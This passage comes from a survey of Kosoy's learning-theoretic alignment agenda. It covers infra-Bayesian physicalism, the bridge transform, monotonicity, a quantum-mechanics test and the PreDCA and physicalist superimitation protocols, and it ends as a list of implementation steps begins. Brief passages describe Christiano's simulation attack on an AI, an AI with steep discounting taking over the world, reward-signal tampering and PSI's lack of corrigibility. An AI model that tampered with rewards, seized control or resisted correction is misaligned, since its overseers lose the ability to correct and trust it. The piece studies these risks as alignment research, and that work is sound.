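Kosoy and Appel argue that having to learn a bridge rule slows practical learners more than it slows a Solomonoff predictor. A Solomonoff predictor makes only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes before it matches any predictor 1,000 bits long, so the bridge rule adds only a limited number of mistakes. For practical learners, the delay can grow much faster with the length of the description. In one standard bound for bandits, the time needed to reach a given regret grows with the square of the information to be learned, so a description twice as long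 takes four times as long to learn. In the password game, every extra bit doubles the time. A malign hypothesis may also make so few wrong predictions that the agent has no chance to discard it before the wrong prediction that matters.

### Which programs does the universe run?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) takes actions and observations out of the foundations and puts computations in their place. The definitions need three ingredients:

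- A computational universe γ is a list of the outputs of all the programs under consideration. Γ is the set of all such lists, including wrong ones, because the agent doesn't know the outputs in advance.
- A physical state φ is a full description of the physical world. Each hypothesis can use its own terms for this, such as atoms, fields or cells on a grid.
- A hypothesis Θ is a convex set of probability distributions over pairs (γ, φ), so it links what programs output to what happens physically.

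The bridge transform adds a fourth item, α, the set of computational universes consistent with the physical facts. If every computational universe in α gives the same output for a program, the physical universe runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If α contains one computational universe in which the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42, then nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

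A distribution over triples (γ, α, φ) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

1. γ is always in α, since the true outputs can't contradict the physical facts.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ, replace every γ by s(γ), and delete the triples in which s(γ) is not in α. The pairs (γ, φ) that remain must still fit Θ. (Their probabilities may add up to less than 1, which the framework allows.)

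The second condition tests whether the physical world depends on an output. If it doesn't, changing the output should lead to a situation that is still possible under the hypothesis.

The smallest interesting universe has one program P, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. The agent doesn't know what P outputs. Suppose first that a machine runs P and switches the lamp on if the output is 1. The only possible pairs of output and lamp state are then (0, off) and (1, on). The triple (1, {0, 1}, on) means that P outputs 1 and the lamp is on, but nothing ran P. It fails the test because changing the output to 0 gives the pair (0, on), which the hypothesis rules out. The triple (1, {1}, on) means that the universe does run P. It passes because 0 is not in {1}, so changing the output to 0 eliminates the triple and leaves nothing that could violate the hypothesis. The same reasoning works for output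 0, so the universe certainly runs P under this hypothesis.

Now suppose the lamp is always off. The triple (1, {0, 1}, off) passes because (0, off) is also possible, which means that perhaps nothing runs P. But (1, {1}, off) also passes, so the bridge transform does not rule out that something runs P.

As an intermediate example, suppose the lamp is on 80% of the time if P outputs 1 and 30% if P outputs 0. Out of 100 cases, the lamp could be on regardless of P in 30 and off regardless of P in 20. In the other 50, it must depend on P. The probability that the universe doesn't run P is therefore at most 50%. In general, this probability is at most 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

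Averaging hypotheses too early destroys this information. For example, a machine runs P under two hypotheses, but it lights the lamp for output 1 under the first and for output 0 under the second. If the agent mixes these hypotheses with equal weight, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on whatever P outputs, as if nothing had run P. The agent therefore has to apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and combine the results afterwards.

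The method also depends on the agent's ignorance of what P outputs. If the agent is sure that P outputs 1, then (0, off) is impossible even when the lamp is always off. The triple (1, {0, 1}, off) then fails the test, so P counts as running. This is why Kosoy thinks the construction needs infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian assigns a definite probability to every output, and the bridge transform then implies, more or less, that every program is always running.

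This invites the objection that whether a program runs seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that an agent that has learned the program's output is itself part of the universe, so the output has left a physical trace, and any other agent who knows this has to agree. They left a formal treatment for later. The objection matters for alignment because an AI and its user should agree about which computations are running if they are to pursue the same goal.

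### How the agent finds itself

The agent's source code is also a program, and it computes the agent's next action from any history of actions and observations. If the universe runs the code on a history, some copy of the agent is having that experience. Suppose that P in the lamp universe is the agent's decision after seeing a red light, and that a robot arm replaces the lamp, moving left if P is 0 and right if P is 1. The bridge transform then shows that the agent exists and sees red. It needs no bridge rule for this because it uses only the fact that the arm's movement depends on the agent's code.

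If a hypothesis contains no copy of the agent, the agent's policy makes no difference under it, so the agent can ignore it when choosing. Hypotheses that explain the agent's existence therefore have more influence on what it does, as they should. Hypotheses with an enormous number of copies also tend to lose influence, since under them almost everything happens whatever the agent chooses.

To evaluate a policy π, Kosoy and Appel keep only the cases in which the agent's code does what π prescribes on every real history. They then take the worst case (using losses instead of rewards, so lower is better):

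loss(π) = the largest expected value of L(γ, α) over the distributions that remain

A history is real if the universe has also run the agent's code on every earlier stage of that history. Under this definition, the agent isn't responsible for what it does when somebody runs its code with false memories. Without that rule, no learning guarantee would be possible, because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative, but they proved that in worlds with a sharp boundary between agent and environment, ordinary cause and effect leads to the same losses as in the usual theory. In Newcomb-like worlds the losses can differ, because a predictor that simulates a selfish agent creates another copy whose experiences count.

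An approximation of AIXI would need a lot of data to learn all this. The Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every computable way of making predictions, but a prior that imitates physicalism has to contain the agent's source code. A highly intelligent agent in AIXI's sense must have long code, so it would start with only a tiny weight on physicalism.

Christiano's attack is still possible against a physicalist agent, but without the penalty for bridge rules, the simulation hypothesis is no longer overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. Kosoy and Appel hoped this would allow a defence based on consensus among the leading hypotheses, but they did not work one out.

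### More computation is never worse

The example of the lamp that is always off shows that the bridge transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason for this was that a closer look at the lamp might reveal fine structure that depends on P, and they wanted a more detailed description of the world to only ever narrow down the possibilities.

The physicalist model restricts what the agent can want. If the agent dislikes the universe running a program P, it can never rule out that P is running. Because it plans for the worst case, it always assumes that P is running and sees no benefit in trying to prevent it. Preferences can therefore make a difference only if running more computations never counts as worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

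Kosoy later illustrated it with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Say the red room is painful, with a loss of 10 if it is the agent's only experience, and the green room is pleasant, with a loss of 1. Monotonicity requires that:

- having neither experience has a loss of at least 10, so never existing is at least as bad as existing in pain;
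- having both experiences, in two copies, has a loss of at most 1, so adding a copy in pain does no harm.

For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and extra copies are never bad. In Kosoy and Appel's version, only the luckiest copy determines the loss. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything valuable, and no world can be worse than an empty one. Many people would disagree. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the principle a "bizarre constraint" on values, for which she had only "wildly speculative explanations".

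Kosoy and Appel had offered four such explanations in 2021. They found it most plausible that a perfect physicalist would obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists, because they evolved without needing to be. The formalism might also be wrong. A third possibility was that an agent can never be certain what follows death, because it has never died before, so someone who prefers death to suffering may expect something other than nothing. The last option was to accept the principle and its odd consequences. About a year later, in a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. Every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

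The practical damage might be limited. Kosoy and Appel considered an AI that learns its user's goals but can represent them only in monotonic form. It would choose wrongly between an empty world and one worse than empty, but they argued that something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create separate worlds, some good and some bad, although it would usually have no reason to. They acknowledged that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

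Some other approaches to alignment would do worse under IBP. In debate, two AIs play a zero-sum game, so one's loss must be the negative of the other's. If neither loss can rise when more programs run, both must be constant. Making an AI care mostly about the near future is meant to leave it with no use for long-term plans, but in IBP it makes no difference when a program runs. An AI with steep discounting would care mainly about its code running on short histories, and Kosoy points out that it could take over the world first and then run its code on whatever short histories it liked.

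### Removing the constraint

Kosoy proposed a solution in a short note, and Ogren wrote it up in April 2025. Ogren is married to Kosoy and credits her with all of the mathematics, so the article is not an independent check. In the new version, a hypothesis is directly about pairs (γ, α), without a physical state. As before, γ must be in α. If the hypothesis allows (γ, α), it must also allow (γ′, α) for every other γ′ in α. The agent therefore can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless the universe computes it somewhere.

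Kosoy summarizes the effect in two rules. If the output of one program determines whether a second one runs, the first must run too. If two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither. Under these rules, a hypothesis can still rule out that a program runs.

Ogren also defines a "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly, it starts from the old one, which he calls "liberal", and keeps only the cases with no more computation than the physical facts require. For the lamp that is always off, it discards (1, {1}, off) and keeps (1, {0, 1}, off), so the universe does not run P. An agent can now prefer that P never runs. In the two-room example, it can rank never existing above existing in pain.

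This also lets an agent avoid mindcrime, which is harming a person by simulating them in enough detail. The agent can estimate how somebody would react without running the full computation that amounts to the reaction. Ogren warns that avoiding mindcrime too strictly could prevent the agent from learning, and suggests ignoring what happens on a single trusted computer.

An agent that gains information should normally only exclude possibilities. The liberal version has this property, but the conservative version doesn't. In the earlier example of the lamp that is always off, the conservative transform implies that nothing runs P while the agent doesn't know P's output. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe does run P, a possibility it had previously excluded. Ogren gives essentially this example.

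Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021. They rejected it as cheap and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 version is better justified, because its hypotheses follow from two natural conditions, and mixing or intersecting these hypotheses always produces valid ones. But nobody has shown that the earlier worry about learning was mistaken. Ogren calls the lack of any learning theory the biggest remaining gap in IBP.

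### What are values about?

IBP also offers an answer to the problem of value ontology, which arises because people care about things they don't observe. Kosoy has several objections to the obvious workaround, which is to convert such goals into goals about observations. Under this workaround, an agent that wants fewer people to have malaria would act on its best estimate of the number, given what it sees. One objection is that a guarantee about the estimate averages over many possible worlds, so it may not hold for the actual number in the real world. Another is that two agents with different sensors would have goals about different things, so there would be no way to define what it means for an AI and its user to want the same thing.

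A deeper difficulty arises when an agent's goals involve concepts that its best physics doesn't contain. For example, an agent that wants paperclips may learn that the world consists of quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel reject giving every hypothesis a translation from fields to paperclips, because this would be another bridge rule, with all the same problems. In IBP, values apply to computations instead. To define an agent that wants diamonds, a theorist picks some theory of matter, defines diamonds in it, and writes a program that simulates the theory. A history full of diamonds is real if the universe runs the corresponding simulation steps, whatever the universe is made of. The same method works for an agent that wants gliders (small moving patterns) in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules. Kosoy and Appel didn't know how to extend the method to theories of matter that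 involve chance.

Kosoy has also pursued the question without physicalism, starting in 2019 with what she calls instrumental reward functions. Roughly, the reward at each moment depends on what the agent could expect to observe from then on under each possible policy. The agent never has to observe the reward, and learning is provably possible. But the approach has no simple, natural way to specify a particular goal such as preventing malaria.

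In 2023 she proposed hidden rewards, which are easier to specify. The designer describes a set of states, with incomplete rules for how they change and what the agent sees in each, and assigns a reward to every state. The agent's hypotheses fill in the missing details. But hidden rewards make learning harder, and ruling out traps is no longer enough. Suppose a lever sends medicine to a distant village when it is up in world 1 and when it is down in world 2, and the agent never hears from the village. The agent can move the lever at any time, so nothing is irreversible, but it will never find out which position is right.

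Kosoy also wanted the ontology to be "undogmatic", meaning compatible with anything the agent might observe. The states express what the agent cares about, and there is no reason the real world should conform to them. It was difficult to find an ontology that was undogmatic, allowed learning, and was not a disguised reward for observations. In 2023 Kosoy had only one kind of example, built from instrumental rewards. She later found a way to construct many more, some with finitely many states. Gergely Szűcs took this as the starting point for a theory of hidden rewards and, according to Kosoy's review, found some interesting combinatorial objects in the process.

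Kosoy thinks there might be a natural way to translate hidden rewards into IBP, which could eventually bring the two approaches together. For now, hidden rewards are easier to fit into existing learning theory, while IBP provides a way to express all agents' goals in the same terms.

### A test on quantum mechanics

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel listed quantum mechanics as an open problem. A physicalist hypothesis assigns probabilities to physical states, but a quantum system has no single distribution over the results of all possible measurements. Szűcs proposed a solution in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024).

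Szűcs's toy universe consists of an agent with a policy and a memory tape, and a quantum environment that the agent observes and acts on. Everything, including the agent, evolves by the usual quantum law, and measurement never collapses it into a definite state. For each possible measurement of the whole universe, the Born rule, the standard quantum formula for probabilities, gives the probability of each result. Szűcs leaves open how the results of different measurements are related, and infra-Bayesianism can represent this uncertainty as a set of distributions. He then uses the bridge transform to find out which histories some copy of the agent experiences.

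Let p be the probability of a group of histories in the Copenhagen interpretation, the textbook approach in which measurement does cause a collapse. Szűcs proved that the highest probability with which no copy of the agent experiences any of these histories lies between

1 − √(1 − (1 − p)²) and 1 − p

If p is 1%, this is between 86% and 99%. The two interpretations agree more closely as p approaches 0 or 1, and differ most in between. For example, suppose the agent measures a quantum bit that is equally likely to give either result. Each result has a 50% chance of not occurring in the Copenhagen interpretation, but at most about a 13% chance in Szűcs's model, because there is usually a copy of the agent for each result.

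The model therefore resembles the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of reality. But Kosoy sees an important difference, because in IBP only some branches are real, according to definite probabilities. She adds that under normal conditions every copy of the agent will, in the long run, see statistics that confirm the textbook predictions.

Szűcs also compared how agents should act under the two interpretations, which can give different expected losses for a single decision. But if losses accumulate over a long time and the agent can always get from any situation to any other, an optimal policy in one interpretation is nearly optimal in the other.

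The choice of interpretation matters in the Wigner's friend puzzle. A friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the laboratory as a whole. In one version, Wigner is certain to get a particular result if nothing has collapsed, but a friend who believes in collapse gives that result a probability of 50%. A friend who wants to influence what Wigner sees may therefore choose a different policy if they believe in collapse than if they expect the whole laboratory to obey the quantum law. Szűcs calculated that IBP recommends the no-collapse policy.

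Kosoy called the article a milestone because she hadn't been sure the approach would work. One reader thought she exaggerated the trouble with the Copenhagen interpretation. Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, and their measurements never conflict, so the interpretation still works for predicting observations. Kosoy had already conceded this, but she objected that the interpretation doesn't define expected utility for an agent that cares about something it doesn't observe. That is a real problem for her theory of agents, though many physicists might not consider it a problem with physics.

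Another reader asked how probabilities could reproduce quantum interference. Kosoy replied that Bell's theorem, the best-known limit on such attempts, rules out only local theories with ordinary probabilities and a single world. Her theory uses sets of probability distributions and has several worlds, although she didn't know whether it was local.

In this model, Szūcs divides the universe into agent and environment by hand, although the framework is meant to avoid this division. The agent's policy is also the only program in the model. A realistic version would have to explain how the agent arises from physics. The article also uses the old, monotonic bridge transform, and Kosoy notes that somebody needs to recheck the results for the new one.

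### A new name and a missing theory

Kosoy now calls the framework Formal Computational Realism. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she first published in November 2023 and keeps more or less up to date, lists it under that name, though Ogren still used the old one in 2025. The new name seems more accurate, since the framework treats computations as fundamental, while the physical description can vary between hypotheses. In Kosoy's account, the universe contains information about computations, and "fundamentally this information is all there is".

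A critic objected that this makes conscious experience even harder to explain than ordinary materialism does. The critic argued that the same information can take different forms. For example, reading the label on a bottle is not the same as drinking the wine. Kosoy's framework assumes that a detailed enough computation of drinking the wine is the experience. The mathematics starts from this assumption, so it can't support it.

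Ogren gives a different argument for the framework. It was designed to solve Cartesian privilege, but it also addresses unobserved rewards, comparing two agents' goals, reasoning about one's own existence, and mindcrime. He thinks an arbitrary solution to Cartesian privilege would be unlikely to do all this by accident. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but for most of these problems IBP so far provides only a way to state what a solution would be, not a proof that any agent can learn to behave that way.

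For such a proof, Kosoy proposes defining learning in IBP as learning how programs behave rather than which physical hypothesis is true, with a training phase before the agent acts. The missing theory would then be largely the same as the one she wants for metacognitive agents.

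## How would physicalist superimitation align an AI, and what did it replace?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) gives an AI a way to work out which programs the universe runs. In this framework a person is also a program, so an AI could in principle find its user in its model of the world and infer what the user wants. In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), an alignment protocol based on this idea. By April 2023 she had simplified it into physicalist superimitation (PSI), which she now calls Computational Superimitation.

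In both versions, nobody has to write down the AI's goal or send it a reward signal. This removes a common failure in which an AI tampers with the signal instead of doing what its designers wanted.

### PreDCA

A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy. The person who pressed the start button is one. So, perhaps, are a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens that could have invaded Earth long ago. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

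1. find all its precursors;
2. classify them as benign (humans), malign or irrelevant (such as animals and earlier AIs);
3. discard the hypothesis if any precursor is malign, because it probably describes a simulation of the kind in Christiano's attack;
4. otherwise, pursue a combination of the human precursors' goals.

The definition of a precursor had a gap. To test whether Alice is a precursor, the AI supposes that she follows a different policy and checks whether its own code would still run. But if the hypothesis includes Alice building the AI, supposing otherwise contradicts it, and the test can't be applied. Kosoy suggested also testing slightly vaguer hypotheses that leave Alice's choice open.

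She was also worried about the classifier. It could use a measure of agency, estimates of each agent's computing power and a rough model of humans from neuroscience, but she had no concrete plan for building it.

Kosoy then noticed that the AI might not need an explicit filter for malign agents. If an AI and its user live in the same universe and see mostly the same things, they may come to believe the same things, in which case a malign hypothesis could not mislead the AI without also misleading the user. Kosoy had discussed theorems about this kind of agreement with Daniel Filan in the 2022 AXRP episode on physicalism. PSI relies on this agreement instead of an explicit filter.

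### A measure of agency

To find its user, an AI first has to recognize agents. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already defined a measure of intelligence, roughly a policy's expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists two limitations of this measure. The measure assumes a particular reward, and its value can change greatly with the programming language used to define the prior.

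Kosoy's alternative is the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM). It searches for the best explanation of a policy π as the pursuit of some goal:

g(π) = max over U and M of [(min over π′ of K(π′)) − K(U, M)]

Here U is a possible goal, expressed as a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and M is a programming language that determines a Solomonoff prior. K is description complexity in bits. The minimum covers all policies π′ that, on average over the prior, achieve U at least as well as π does.

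For example, suppose it takes 300 bits to describe a goal and a prior, and every policy that does as well as π takes at least 1,000 bits. Then π scores at least 700. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

The subtraction deals with an old objection to inferring goals from behaviour. Any policy is perfectly optimal for the goal of "doing exactly what I do", so a rock could count as an ideal agent whose goal is to lie still. But if a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, so does the goal of following it exactly. The two cancel, so this goal contributes a score of about 0. A rock's policy of never doing anything might take 10 bits to describe, and its score can't be much higher than 10, because no computable policy can score much more than its own complexity.

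AIXI has an infinite score. Changing the language used to measure complexity changes any score by at most a constant, which removes one limitation of Legg and Hutter's measure. Kosoy knew little else about ADAM's properties, but she conjectured that behaviour generated by coin tosses, which is usually complex but aimless, has a low score on average.

PreDCA used a similar measure based on random policies. If one random policy in a million does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores about 20 bits minus the goal's complexity. A reader asked how the random policies are drawn, which greatly affects the score. If every action is a coin toss, a particular sequence of a million actions has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). An agent with a 1,000-bit program would then score a million bits for the trivial goal, minus only 1,000 for the goal's complexity. In Kosoy's 2023 version, the policies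 come from a Solomonoff prior, which gives the agent's own program a probability of about 2^(−1,000), so the trivial goal again scores zero.

A commenter on the 2023 report found a more serious problem: explicit optimizers can be very short programs. For example, a program that solves sudoku puzzles by trying every possible grid is barely longer than the rules, so even a perfect solver scores near 0 for the goal of solving them. The program might need longer than the age of the universe, but K ignores running time. Kosoy replied that she expected this version of ADAM to be only a toy model, and that a realistic one would also count computing time, preferably using the frugal universal prior. Until somebody finds such a prior, the measure can't be expected to identify people.

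### From behaviour to goals

If the prior is known, the natural candidates for an agent's goal are the utility functions that give the agent the highest or nearly the highest score. Kosoy conjectured that these functions are almost unique for an ideal agent. If one policy is AIXI for two utility functions, then near any possible history, one function should be a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant.

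The conjecture is false as stated because, as a reader pointed out, one can change the utility of situations the agent never gets into. The reader also suggested transforming the utility function without changing which outcomes are best, for instance by squaring it, but this doesn't work because it changes how the agent handles risk. A guaranteed utility of 0.6 is better than a coin toss between 0 and 1, but squaring lowers the guaranteed option to 0.36 and leaves the coin toss at 0.5. Kosoy suggested some ways to repair the conjecture but has not proved any version of it.

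Such situations matter to an alignment protocol because a powerful AI is likely to create some that its user would never have reached alone. Delegation had a similar problem in the case of the person who refused to bet on beating Kasparov at chess.

Even a correct uniqueness theorem would not be enough. A policy probably reveals its goal exactly only if its score is infinite, and then it is already optimal and nobody can improve on it. People have finite scores, and errors in inferring their goals could cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing those goals better. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore looks for an advantage that the AI, called the imitator, could have over the person, called the original:

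- The imitator could have more actions and observations, which a translation rule relates to those of the original. But an AI that has the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is very different from a person who really does.
- The two could act side by side, with the imitator seeing everything the original sees. The AI would then be arranging the person's experiences, real or not, and it is unclear how an AI could observe a person so completely.
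- The imitator could have a better computer, and so run programs faster than the original or run programs the original can't run at all.

Kosoy prefers the third option because she wants the AI to think better than a person, not just to have better sensors and tools. This option requires the theory of metacognitive agents.

### Finding the user

A camera in a room records only some of what a person does, and nothing of what they would have done in other circumstances. It is also unclear where the person ends. Their inputs could be light on the retina or signals at the edge of the brain, and their inner monologue might count as an input or an output. Even if the designers choose muscle movements as the outputs and attach sensors to the muscles, the AI may learn to care about the sensors.

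PSI uses the bridge transform to identify which programs are running and ADAM to identify which of those programs are agents. Since an agent is a program, finding a person's program gives the AI their whole policy, including how they would respond to situations that never arose. A metacognitive version of ADAM might also treat some of a person's thoughts as programs they ran and outputs they received, which would let the AI infer their values from more than visible behaviour.

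The universe may contain many agents, including animals, aliens, other AIs and the AI's own descendants. To find its user among them, the AI looks for an agent that forms a short causal loop with it. The AI is switched on in a room where the user can read everything it prints and a camera shows it much of what the user does. Within seconds, the AI's words affect the user and the user's reaction affects the AI. A loop with somebody on the Moon would take at least about 2.6 seconds, because light takes that long to go there and back.

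PreDCA's method for measuring these influences was to suppose that one agent acts at random at some moment, then check how much information another agent's later observations contain about that action. For a user reading the AI's screen, this amount is almost the maximum possible.

The AI adopts the goals the user had before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing the user. It would therefore also keep serving those goals if the user later changed their mind, unless the original goals include a wish to keep learning and reconsidering.

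One reader asked what would happen if somebody erased or faked the evidence of the user's past. Another replied that events leave so many traces that a capable AI would probably notice. The first reader doubted that enough traces would survive if somebody destroyed many at once, and asked whether anyone could put an upper limit on how much would be lost, which nobody has done so far.

### The full specification

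For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI identifies all agents and then the user. If it finds no user or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ ζ(Θ) · V(π, Θ), summed over the remaining hypotheses Θ

where ζ(Θ) is the weight of the hypothesis and V(π, Θ) measures how well π serves the person who is the user under Θ.

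For example, suppose the AI gives 70% to a hypothesis in which Ann is the user and 30% to one in which Ben is. Policy X is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.2 to Ben, and policy Y is worth 0.7 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben. X has an average of 0.69 and Y has 0.73, so the AI chooses Y. (A policy can include instructions such as "find out who the user is, then help them", which may do better than both.)

This simple version doesn't allow for trade between possible users. In the universe where Ann is the user, the AI considers only Ann's wishes, although Ben might care about what happens there too. Suppose the two universes are equally likely, and in each the AI could raise the absent user's utility by 5 while lowering the present user's by 1. If it did so in both, Ann and Ben would each gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 on average.

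To allow this, Kosoy has the AI also infer each possible user's prior and then work out a Nash bargain between these users. The Nash bargain is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what the simple version would have given each of them. Each user's prior and utility function determine how much an agreement is worth to them.

All of this assumes a single real user, and Kosoy leaves the extension to groups of people as "an exercise to the reader". She speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have influenced its creation. A practical learner would have to approximate the specification without examining every hypothesis.

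### A definition of alignment and a conjecture about beliefs

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a formal criterion under which an AI is aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated with the user's own beliefs.

The criterion concerns the beliefs the AI starts from, so an AI that initially shares the user's mistaken beliefs can still gather more evidence. Suppose a user must choose between two medicines and thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is the one that works. Alone, the user would choose the first and expect to be right 60% of the time. An AI that starts from the same beliefs but can run a decisive test will always choose correctly, so by their own standards the user should prefer to let the AI choose.

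The criterion has two parts. Axiological alignment means having the user's goals, and roughly corresponds to what other researchers call outer alignment. Epistemic alignment means starting from beliefs compatible with the user's. According to Kosoy, epistemic alignment implies inner alignment, which means that no harmful agents form inside the AI's learned models. She treats such an agent as part of a hypothesis, so if the AI's starting beliefs differ too much from the user's, it may accept a hypothesis the user would have rejected, and that hypothesis may contain a harmful agent.

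The case for epistemic alignment depends on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. Under this conjecture, two IBP agents that live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence should come to have similar beliefs.

Agents like AIXI don't have this property, because each gives itself a special place in the universe. Suppose Alice is a powerful politician and Bob is her assistant. Somebody who wants to influence the world has more reason to simulate Alice's experiences than Bob's, so Alice takes the possibility that she is in a simulation more seriously than Bob does. If Bob also comes to believe he is in a simulation, it will probably be a different one, designed around him.

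If Alice and Bob are physicalist agents, they should give similar probabilities to the hypothesis that Alice is in a simulation. Alice sees Bob every day, so a convincing simulation of her life has to include a simulation of him. Bob believes that he exists wherever his program runs, so he also expects to be in Alice's simulation if there is one.

This becomes an answer to Christiano's attack if Alice is the AI and Bob is its user. A simulation that deceives the AI has to contain the user, who should then find the simulation as plausible as the AI does. The user is still the person in the room in that simulation, so the AI still pursues the right person's goals.

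The attacker might save effort by simulating the user only roughly, in which case the real user would not recognize the simulated person as themselves. Kosoy replies that the simulation must still be good enough that the AI doesn't notice the difference. If this proves to be a problem, the AI could be designed to accept rough copies as users too.

Even if the conjecture is true, it would guarantee only that the AI and its user agree, and both could be wrong. If the attacker's hypothesis convinced both of them, the AI could do serious damage on Earth and still meet the formal criterion. Avoiding this therefore depends heavily on the earlier argument that physicalism removes the simulation hypothesis's overwhelming advantage in simplicity.

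The conjecture is also informal. IBP has no general rule for updating beliefs, so the agents' later "beliefs" are clear only in terms of how they behave. In 2022 Kosoy thought the agents might also need similar goals. That could make the argument circular, since the AI has to identify the user correctly before it can have the user's goals. The 2023 version drops this condition without a proof that it is unnecessary.

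Another gap is the difference between the AI's prior and the user's, which Kosoy expects to be comparable to the difference between two programming languages. Enough evidence would overcome this in a world without traps, but if there are traps, the first mistake could be fatal. She thinks this may be a reason to use the user's inferred prior more.

Some readers of PreDCA thought it missed the usual problem of inner alignment. A practical AI can't check every hypothesis or plan, so it will use shortcuts, and a harmful optimizer might develop within those shortcuts without being part of any hypothesis. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, and that this convergence would be a mathematical fact or at least a well-supported conjecture. Such algorithms already exist for small MDPs. One reader concluded that PreDCA had assumed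 away the core problem. That seems right about the protocol alone, so PreDCA depends heavily on the theory of efficient learning that Kosoy wants to develop first.

### Do people fit the model?

A common objection is that people have no utility function, because they are irrational and inconsistent. Kosoy doubts that much of the research on irrational behaviour would replicate. She mainly argues that people recognize their irrational choices as mistakes and often change their behaviour when they learn about these mistakes. This suggests the choices are not what they really want.

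She also argues that alignment is a question about what people ought to do, so anyone who asks which AI humanity should build already assumes that people have values and can choose according to them. This is a good answer to somebody who thinks human values don't exist but still wants a safe AI, but it doesn't show that a person's values are definite enough for ADAM to find them. Kosoy agrees that philosophy can't settle the matter and would test the theory against cognitive science.

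It is less clear that people are physicalist agents. PSI needs to know whether to interpret the user as an agent who gives their own experiences a special place in the universe (a Cartesian agent) or as one who doesn't. In 2023 Kosoy saw three possibilities:

- People are physicalists, at least after enough reflection, and so is the AI. It was then hard to explain why human values should obey the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations is never worse.
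- People are Cartesian agents, and the AI is a "transcartesian" agent that gives the user a special place instead of itself. Kosoy had only an early sketch of how to formalize this.
- People are Cartesian agents and the AI is a physicalist, so somebody has to translate the user's goals into physicalist ones. Under monotonicity, the AI would ignore any wish that certain computations not run. Kosoy hoped this wouldn't matter much, because the AI would have little reason to run them.

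The new definitions in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* remove monotonicity, which makes the first and third options more attractive. They don't show which kind of agent people are. That question also matters for the agreement conjecture, which applies only if the user is a physicalist.

The AI may also choose the wrong user. Kosoy warns that the designers must set the ADAM threshold correctly and make sure there are no other agents in the room. If the threshold is too low, an insect near the screen might count as a second user, and the AI would then discard even the true hypothesis for having two users. If the threshold is too high, the AI may find no user and discard the true hypothesis for that reason. Kosoy offers no way to choose the threshold, and the present version of ADAM can't provide one.

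### How it compares with delegation

PSI involves the human in a very different way from delegative reinforcement learning (DRL).

| | DRL | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Human's task while the AI runs | take over whenever the AI asks | none |
| What the human must be like | never enters a trap, sometimes takes the best action | has goals the AI can infer, and preferably reasons as a physicalist with a similar prior |
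| Source of the AI's goals | a reward signal, or the advisor's choices in the inverse version | the user's policy before the AI had any influence |
| Source of safety | the AI takes only actions the advisor might take | the AI has the user's goals and compatible beliefs |
| Protection against traps | the advisor's knowledge | the AI's prior, which the designers may have to adjust |
| Answer to Christiano's attack | delegate at the crucial moment | agreement between the AI and the user |
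| What is proved | a regret bound for a finite list of worlds with finitely many visible states | a few simple properties of ADAM, but nothing about the whole protocol |

PSI avoids Jessica Taylor's objection about the nuclear reactor, because the user doesn't have to judge whether the AI's plans are safe. Kosoy also thinks PSI is the only protocol with an account of how to achieve robust inner alignment.

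The drawback is that designers must get much more right before they switch the AI on. In DRL, an advisor can correct the AI's model of the world while it runs. If PSI identifies the wrong user or infers their goals incorrectly, the protocol has no step that lets a person notice and intervene.

In 2022 Kosoy listed this "incorrigibility" among PreDCA's weaknesses. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people, it defers to them only as far as their inferred goals require. She doubted that corrigibility was defined well enough to be a solvable problem, and thought it might turn out to be a confusion. But she expected good interpretability tools, which let people inspect an AI's reasoning, to reduce the danger.

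She also thinks that "agent" and "values" are natural concepts, so "find this agent and what it values" may be easier to specify than a limited task. A well-known example is to copy a strawberry exactly, cell by cell, and then do nothing else. No person wants only this, so the AI has nobody to learn the goal from, whereas any user can serve as an example of human values.

In 2022 Kosoy suggested combining PreDCA with her Hippocratic principle of doing no worse than the user would alone. This would protect users from an AI that has the right goals but makes a catastrophic mistake out of ignorance. The 2023 description of PSI does not include this safeguard.

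### From theory to a working AI

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out four steps towards an implementation:

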